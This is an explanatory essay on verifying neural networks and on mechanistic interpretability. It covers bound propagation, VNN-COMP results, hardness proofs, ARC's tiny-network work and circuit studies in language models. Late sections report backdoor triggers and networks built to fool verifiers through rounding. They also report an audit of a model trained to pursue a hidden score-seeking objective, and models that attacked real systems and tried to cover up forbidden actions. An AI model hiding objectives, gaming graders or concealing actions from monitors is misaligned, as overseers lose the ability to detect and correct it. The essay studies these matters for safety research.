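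The network puts an input in class A if y is positive and in class B otherwise. For the input (2, 1), y is 12 − 4 − 0 + 1 = 9, so the class is A. We want to know whether the class stays A when x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> can each change by up to 1, so x<sub>1</sub> lies between 1 and 3 and x<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 2.

The verifier first propagates bounds, which means working out the range of each neuron's total from the ranges of its inputs.

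| Neuron | Range of its total | State |
|---|---|---|
| h<sub>1</sub> | 1 to 5 | always on |
| h<sub>2</sub> | −1 to 3 | unstable |
| h<sub>3</sub> | −5 to −1 | always off |

Only h<sub>2</sub> is an unstable neuron, one that can be either on or off within the set of inputs. The ranges give a lower bound on the output of 4 × 1 − 4 × 3 + 1 = −7, which doesn't settle the question. This calculation treats the ranges of h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> as independent, although both neurons depend on x<sub>1</sub>. No input produces −7, because h<sub>1</sub> is 1 only when x<sub>1</sub> is 1, and h<sub>2</sub> is 3 only when x<sub>1</sub> is 3.

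A better method keeps every bound as a formula in x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. An unstable neuron has no single linear formula, but its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of its range. For h<sub>2</sub>, that line runs from 0 when the total is −1 to 3 when the total is 3, so h<sub>2</sub> ≤ ¾(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1). Putting this into the formula for y gives

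y ≥ 4(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − 3(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1) + 1 = x<sub>1</sub> + 7x<sub>2</sub> − 2 ≥ −1.

This is much closer, but still not positive. The verifier therefore splits on h<sub>2</sub> and treats its two states separately:

- If h<sub>2</sub> is on, it equals x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>, so y = 8x<sub>2</sub> + 1, which is at least 1.
- If h<sub>2</sub> is off, it equals 0, so y = 4(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) + 1, which is at least 5.

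The output is positive in both cases, so it is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, and the network is locally robust at (2, 1). In a larger network, some cases would still be undecided, and the verifier would split those again on another unstable neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes software that computes bounds for up to hundreds of thousands of such cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

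### Counting cases

With k unstable neurons, a verifier has at most 2<sup>k</sup> cases to check. In each case, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find its lowest value in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. A network with a million neurons, ten of them unstable, therefore needs at most 1,024 cases, while a network with 60 neurons, all unstable, could need more than 10<sup>18</sup>.

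The number of unstable neurons depends on the question as well as the network. In the worked example, it changes with the radius.

| Radius around (2, 1) | Unstable neurons | Cases at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |

At radius 2 the answer changes too, because the input (4, −1) gives y = −7.

Engineers can also add unstable neurons without changing what a network does. The total z that enters h<sub>1</sub> lies between 1 and 5, so h<sub>1</sub> passes on z unchanged. An engineer could replace h<sub>1</sub> with two neurons, ReLU(z − 3) and ReLU(3 − z), because ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3 = z. Each input in the region would still produce the same output as before, but the network would have three unstable neurons instead of one.

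The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, includes a set of problems based on this idea. The set mixes original networks with versions rewritten by a program called ReluSplitter, which compute the same function but have more unstable neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the two best tools solved all 120 problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that propagates bounds but never splits, solved 52.

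Size still has some effect. Other things being equal, a larger network is likely to have more unstable neurons, and each set of bounds takes longer to compute. Bounds also tend to loosen as they pass through more layers, so a verifier may have to treat a neuron deep in the network as unstable when it isn't.

### Hardness results

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange showed in 2021 that this holds even for networks with a single hidden layer, like the one in the example.

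One layer is enough because it can represent a logical formula. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable. If one condition in the formula is "a or b or not c", then for inputs of 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when the condition is false and 0 when it is true. With one such neuron per condition, their outputs add up to the number of false conditions. To exclude in-between values such as 0.5, the network also computes the sum of ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input makes both sums zero exactly when the formula can be made true, so a fast verifier for all such networks could also solve SAT quickly.

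Most of the neurons in this construction are unstable, as we would expect of a hard case. But verifiers can still handle these networks when the formulas are small. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built in a similar way from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them.

This hardness extends to transformers, the networks behind language models. They alternate ordinary layers of neurons with attention, which mixes information from different positions in a text. If we ignore the rescaling steps in many designs, a transformer whose attention contributes nothing is an ordinary network at each position. Many transformers use smooth curves in place of ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that verification is then at least as hard, though researchers have not established exactly how hard. A smooth neuron has no on and off states to split on, so a verifier must cut its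 range into pieces and bound the curve on each.

### How far the tools reach

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, thirteen tools competed on 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into subproblems, proved only 544 properties.

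| What the network does | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN (1st) | Solved by PyRAT (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls a simulated drone | 275 | 100% | 10% |
| Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Classifies images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 62% | 35% |
| Classifies images into 100 types | 2.5–3.8 million | 80% | 60% |
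| Classifies images (VGG16) | 138 million | 100% | 83% |

Verifiers' success does not fall steadily as networks grow. PyRAT proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGG16 but none of the 68 true properties of the drone controller, even though VGG16 has about half a million times as many parameters. The drone problems concern the controller's stability across a whole region of positions and speeds, while some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change. PyRAT also had about half a minute for each drone problem, compared with 20 minutes for each VGG16 problem.

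The percentages also depend on which problems each set includes. The designers of the two sets with the lowest scores removed problems that a simple bound calculation could solve. In the transformer set, they also removed problems with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof might go unnoticed. ACT, another tool, claimed proofs for all 200 problems in that set, but Ladner and colleagues count ten incorrect results for it on other sets.

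Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has become much faster, although the networks are the same size. Each has 300 neurons. When researchers first verified them, proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

For very large networks, memory can run out before the number of cases becomes a problem. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin addressed this by splitting the calculation across two GPUs. On a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about 1.07 billion weights, one method cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The test measured memory and did not prove any property of the network. In deeper networks, this method gave much looser bounds because it used separate ranges for some layers. A second method stores the weights in pieces and reassembles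 each layer when needed. It saved less memory but left the bounds unchanged, and it completed a proof for one of the 100-type image classifiers. More GPUs can therefore make room for more parameters, but the number of cases still doubles with each unstable neuron.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, an October 2026 proposal, avoids splitting by converting a transformer into a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a number on each transition. The automaton computes a text's value by multiplying the numbers along each route the text can take and adding the results. Computer scientists already have algorithms for comparing and verifying such machines.

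The conversion first rewrites attention as a running weighted average, updated after each piece of text. The published formula divides by the total weight once too often, but this is easy to correct. The conversion then builds a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. If every row is a combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the model exactly. Otherwise, the automaton can only approximate the model.

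The conversion covers transformers with one layer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, the table has more than 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> entries even when beginnings and endings are at most two pieces each. A transformer with very few parameters would need a table of the same size if it had the same vocabulary.

A separate procedure gives a statistical guarantee by comparing samples of a model's output with an automaton. If the differences between the probabilities that the two assign to each output add up to at most 0.01, the probability of any kind of output differs by at most 0.005. In up to one reply in 200, the model could therefore still give an answer that the automaton never gives.

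### The claim about ten million parameters

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) puts the limit of formal verification at roughly 10<sup>7</sup> parameters. According to the paper, tools run out of time or give bounds that are too loose beyond this size, which leaves modern image networks and all current language models "effectively unverifiable".

Some large neural networks can be verified. VGG16 has about 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it in the competition. It also solved 20 of 21 problems about image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters.

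The claim that large systems cannot be verified is closer to the truth for tools that translate the whole network into one problem for a general-purpose solver. The α,β-CROWN team uses that approach only for smaller networks. Tools that verify a network's program code reach their limit at much smaller sizes. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 examples, none with more than 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave the right verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. A limit on the number of parameters therefore applies to a particular method, and other methods may have very different limits.

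Childress and colleagues were concerned with backdoors and asked whether any input very close to a normal one could activate a hidden branch of the network. But a trigger need not be close to a normal input. A bright sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside the region that a proof of local robustness covers. Even for a tiny network, such a proof would not rule out a backdoor triggered by the sticker.

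### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify without making it smaller. In the worked example, suppose the weight on h<sub>2</sub> is −1 instead of −4. The first, crudest calculation then gives a lowest output of 4 × 1 − 3 + 1 = 2, so the verifier can prove local robustness without splitting. But the input (4, −1), which used to give −7, now gives 8. If that input really belongs to class B, the network has lost accuracy.

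Certified training makes such changes automatically. Ordinary training penalises a network for wrong answers on its training examples, while certified training also penalises it for the worst output that the bounds allow near each example. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that classify small colour images into ten types. For each network, α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images.

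| Radius | Network | Right answers | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

A radius of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight steps, which makes the region far larger. Yet the verifier left fewer images undecided at this radius, because the developers had trained those networks to withstand larger changes. Even among the images that the normal-width networks classified correctly, the undecided share fell from 7.9% to 2.3%. The wide network left more than twice as many images undecided as the normal-width one at the smaller radius, but width made almost no difference at the larger radius.

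Networks trained at the larger radius get only about 57% of these images right, compared with more than 95% for networks trained only for accuracy. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives a reason to expect a similar loss of accuracy in language models. Forcing a transformer's output to change only slowly with its input also prevents attention from picking out one word sharply from the rest, which the model needs to be able to do.

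### When the proof describes a different network

Most verifiers treat a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a property correctly proved for the ideal network can therefore fail to hold for the network that people run.

A verifier could correctly prove that a network is safe in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network does harm on ordinary inputs because the computer rounds numbers. For example, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> is exactly 1, but the 32-bit format that many networks use can't store 16,777,217 (2<sup>24</sup> + 1), so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216 and gets 0. An attacker can use this as a switch that turns on harmful behaviour whenever the result is 0, which never happens in exact arithmetic. The order in which a computer adds numbers can act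 as a switch in the same way, and on parallel hardware that order may vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues built networks of this kind and fooled every verifier they tested.

These networks were designed to deceive, and a network trained without that aim is unlikely to contain such a switch. Rounding can still change a network's answer when the input is close to the boundary between two classes. One remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which limits the rounding error in advance. Another is to verify the program code itself, but Manino and colleagues found that the tools for this can handle only very small networks.

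Verifiers also have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. A verifier could output a proof for a separate program to check, but such proofs grow with the number of splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging neurons whose outputs have similar ranges and widening the bounds to cover the error. The verifier then proves the property for the smaller network and separately proves that the result carries over to the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues expect this to shorten the proofs but have not yet tested it.

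### What this means for language models

Local robustness suits images because a tiny change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same. Text has no equivalent, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it. Researchers therefore usually work with the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text.

For example, VNN-COMP includes two sentence classifiers. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Of 1,080 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved 418 and found counterexamples to the other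 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be something no user could type. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar calculations to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. It reports that, for 40% of the inputs tested, changing the numbers that represent the text by up to 0.002 did not change the model's choice of next word or word fragment. The method estimates its bounds and multiplies them by a safety factor, so this is not a strict proof. Some bounds were still too narrow with a factor of 1.5, but sampling found no errors with a factor of 2.

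Even a strict proof of local robustness would establish very little about a language model's conduct. It covers only inputs close to a single prompt, and usually only one step of the reply, but the model's conduct depends on long replies to prompts that nobody has chosen in advance. Local robustness also requires only that the answer stay the same, so a model that told the same lie in response to every slight variation of a question would pass. If someone wrote an acceptable specification of honesty, a verifier would have to prove that the model met it throughout whole conversations, and might need an understanding of the model's internal mechanism to keep the number of cases manageable.

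## Reading a model's internal mechanisms

The tools that compete in VNN-COMP calculate what a network's neurons can output, but their users needn't know what any neuron is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activations (the numbers its neurons pass on) to try to work out what procedure it has learned, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a compiled program. If they succeeded, they could group cases that a verifier now has to check one by one, and they would refute Arvan's premise that people can study a model's internals only by observing them in particular situations. The usual objection is that a network with billions of parameters is too large to read.

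### What an explanation needs before it counts

Suppose a network takes four numbers and returns the largest. A researcher might explain that it gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it. This explanation helps to verify the network only if it is faithful, meaning the network really works this way. Correct outputs don't establish this, because a network that had memorised the answers would give the same ones. The explanation must also cover the inputs that matter, since the network may process small numbers differently from the ones the researcher looked at. Because any short explanation ignores most of the network's weights, the researcher also needs a bound on how far those weights could change the output.

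Researchers often test faithfulness by ablation, which means switching off parts of a network or freezing them at their average values. If the network can still do a task with everything frozen except a small group of connected parts, that group is enough for the task, and researchers call it a circuit. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that different methods of analysis can produce several distinct circuits for the same behaviour.

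A circuit may also fail on inputs unlike those that researchers used to find it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. Circuits found with one wording of an arithmetic question scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on all three wordings tried. In a task whose inputs contained two to eight commas, a circuit found on five-comma inputs scored at least 0.91 whatever the number of commas, but one found on three-comma inputs never scored above 0.68.

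### Networks with ten parameters, and with 432

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and learned simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks for this task are recurrent, which means they read the list one number at a time and update their neurons after each one.

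One of them handles lists of two numbers with two neurons and ten parameters. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. After reading x and then y, its neurons hold

ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y).

The model picks the first position if the first neuron has the higher value, and the second position if the second does. For the inputs 3 and 5, the first neuron holds 2 and the second holds 0, so the model correctly picks the first position.

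The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights don't balance exactly. ARC proved that the network's choice depends on the sign of ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that vary between regions of inputs. Where x and y are close together, a and b agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when x and y are almost equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

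ARC also has a stricter test of understanding, which measures how much luck the explanation still assumes. Each yes-or-no check that could have gone the other way counts as one bit, and a match to one part in 2,048 counts as eleven. The explanation totals 40 bits, with 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing a with b in four regions, and 22 for two close matches. By ARC's standard, researchers fully understand a network if this total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training put into the weights. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly qualifies.

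| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Accuracy estimated from the weights, compared with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | much cheaper |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as good |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no competitive estimate |

ARC believes that it more or less fully understands the 32-parameter network, but not the one with 432 parameters. It has worked out five of the larger network's 16 neurons. For instance, one holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and ARC has no bound on the errors in its approximations. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights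 as efficiently as by random testing.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into guarantees for transformers with about 8,300 parameters, more than the few hundred that the table might suggest is the limit of understanding. They trained 151 of these transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

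The transformers work much as the researcher in the earlier example supposed. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the transformer then copies the number with the most weight. To turn this explanation into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues calculated the lowest accuracy that could result if everything the explanation left out caused as many errors as possible.

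Their best compromise uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Whether a particular wrong answer beats the right one depends on the sign of a sum with one term for each number in the list. Let the list contain the largest number m, the final number q, and two others, a and b. Leaving aside the order of the numbers, the right answer wins if

f(m) + f(q) + f(a) + f(b) < 0,

where f is the term that each number contributes. The left side is the average of f(m) + f(q) + 2f(a) and f(m) + f(q) + 2f(b). If the transformer is right when a appears twice, and also when b does, it must therefore be right when each appears once. The proof needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst about their order.

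| Method of proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the leftover parts | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% |

Using the explanation cut the work about four-million-fold and lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points. Relying on more of the explanation shortened the proofs further but made the guarantees much weaker. With the crudest treatment of one leftover part, a proof guaranteed the right answer for only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

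Gross and colleagues attribute this to "structureless" errors, small leftover effects with no pattern that anyone can describe. Suppose 100 parts of a network can each shift the output by up to 0.01. If the shifts are unrelated, they will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be 0.1 or less. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show why the shifts don't all point the same way. A larger network usually has more parts, so size does make the proof harder here. How much harder depends on how much of the network the explanation covers.

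ARC wants an estimate that competes with random testing, which is a harder target than a guarantee of 95%. Still, the transformer is easier to analyse, despite having almost twenty times as many parameters as the recurrent network on which ARC failed. The transformer combines its four numbers in a single step, whereas the recurrent network passes its state through the same weights ten times, so errors in an approximation carry forward and the number of on-or-off combinations can grow exponentially with the length of the list.

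### Estimating rare outputs from the weights

An explanation can be especially useful for failures too rare to find by testing. Suppose a network reads ten independent bits, each with probability 1/10 of being 1, and raises an alarm exactly when all ten are 1. The alarm has a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup>, so a tester would need about ten billion runs on average to see it. Someone who can tell from the weights that the alarm requires all ten bits to be 1 can calculate this probability by multiplying the ten individual probabilities.

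In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods for estimating how often small language models produce rare outputs. They chose outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computing as 65,000 runs of the model, so random testing would seldom see such an output even once. One alternative fits a probability distribution to the model's final activations and calculates how often they would produce the output. This beat random testing, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling uses the model's weights to find inputs that make the output more likely, tests those inputs more often, and corrects the estimate for having favoured them.

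The most successful method so far uses the weights to guide sampling rather than replace it. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a network, some method that reasons from the weights will always estimate at least as accurately as random testing for the same amount of computing. If that is true, a large network is no harder to analyse in this way than to test. But the conjecture could be true even if nobody can find the advice, which might include the secret key to a backdoor. The methods also produce estimates rather than bounds, so they can be wrong without warning. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls its plan to find such explanations and use them against misalignment "an ambitious bet".

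### Circuits in language models

Language models seemed to present a further problem, because most of their neurons respond to many apparently unrelated things. Researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. To separate the concepts, they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), reports that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. He adds that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean that the company had found at most 3% of those in Sonnet.

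An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others while a model answered one prompt. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

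The main weakness of attribution graphs is their limited coverage. The researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a perfect graph explains only one prompt. The graphs also contain error terms for whatever the features fail to capture, and there is no bound on the effect those terms might have for other prompts.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller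 than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and attention carries that information to the end of the text. Freezing everything outside such circuits left performance on the tasks intact, while removing the circuits ruined it.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested inside other lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. This explanation implies that a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly, a failure outside the examples that had produced the explanation. Gao and colleagues confirmed this failure in the full model, and found that long lists also caused it in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

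Larger models were easier to read in these experiments. When Gao and colleagues widened a model, increasing its total parameters but keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller, because each neuron had fewer connections. However, they have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

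Reading each circuit by hand took about a day. Amodei expects a language model to contain millions of circuits, and at that rate one person would need about 4,000 working years to read a million. The work grows in proportion to the number of circuits, not exponentially, so AI agents might be able to do it. The 4,000-year estimate doesn't include the work of understanding how circuits interact.

Finding the circuits can be hard too. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable in the worst case, though some more modest ones are not. Suppose a network represents a logical formula. If no values make the formula true, the network always outputs 0, and an empty circuit reproduces it. A method that always found the smallest circuit could therefore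 be used to solve SAT. As with SAT, though, these results concern the worst case as networks grow, and don't establish that trained networks are among the hard cases. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes automated searches that return circuits with provable guarantees.

### Whether larger models are harder to read

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had been wrong to give up on individual neurons. The clearest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When the network was retrained with an improved architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes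 and found all of them broadly readable. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds of car.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job in each direction (positive or negative). In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons. Better tools account for part of the change, but the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job.

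*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, provides similar evidence. It describes a neuron that is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron contributes the name John to the output, which explains a combination that would otherwise look arbitrary. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

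*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a 35-billion-parameter model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised blocks made its predictions only 2.9% worse. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Given these descriptions, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that would activate a neuron from random text. When the researchers replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description, this undid 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair.

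These results are encouraging for research but fall well short of what verification requires. A 2.9% loss averaged over ordinary text could hide a complete change of behaviour on rare inputs, and nobody has bounded the effect of the unrecovered 27%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replies to Goodfire that the field was originally meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, so it matters which prompts researchers study. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the question. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership.

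*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests size more directly. It measures how many neurons each of 23 models must keep active for every piece of text to keep its predictions from getting more than 2.9% worse.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
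| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Researchers have more to read for each piece of text in a larger model, but the amount grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Size is also a poor guide across model families, since the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. These counts don't measure how easy the neurons are to interpret, and even 14,000 neurons are too many for a person to follow.

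### Audits for planted objectives

Researchers can test interpretability tools by planting a flaw in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from the automatic grader used in training, even when that made its answers worse. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Three found the hidden objective by examining the model's internal features, questioning it in unusual ways and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. Because all four teams investigated the same model, the fourth probably failed because of its limited access rather than the model's size, though four teams are too few to be sure.

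In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had added. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which the models' lower test scores alone would not reveal. However, individual neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples.

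Finding a flaw is easier than establishing that there is none. Suppose audits catch three in four flaws, and an assessor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one. After a clean audit, that probability falls to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.9), or about 2.7%. This is useful assurance, but it depends on natural flaws being as easy to find as planted ones. Charbel-Raphaël gives a reason to doubt this in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) and in a later review of that essay. Researchers who look for features using only text without a model's trigger shouldn't expect to find the features that the trigger would activate.

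### Whether the research can succeed

Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025, he bet strongly that researchers would achieve this within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worried that AI might advance faster than researchers' ability to read its internal mechanisms.

Two of the leading teams have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand how networks work to research likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months.

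Lindsey argues for white-box methods largely because they are urgently needed. Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what drove this behaviour. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. These methods therefore become more necessary as models become more capable, even if a full explanation remains far off.

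Some critics think a language model can't be fully explained. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that a complete set of readable rules for a language model would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written AI that was popular in the 1980s. Expert systems proved much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist. But people's failure to write good enough rules by hand doesn't rule out a much longer set extracted from a trained model.

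Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs. But verification doesn't require an explanation that reproduces every output. A table of random numbers has no short description, but a computer can still check that no entry exceeds a given limit.

*The limited upside of interpretability* bases its pessimism on computational irreducibility, which means that the quickest way to find out what a system will do is to run it. The essay compares large AI models to ecosystems and brains, and cites the Human Brain Project, which cost $1.6 billion and failed to produce an accurate simulation of the brain. But irreducibility doesn't depend on size. The essay's own source notes that simple rules can also produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them. Irreducibility doesn't prevent verification either, since engineers can prove an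 adder correct without running it.

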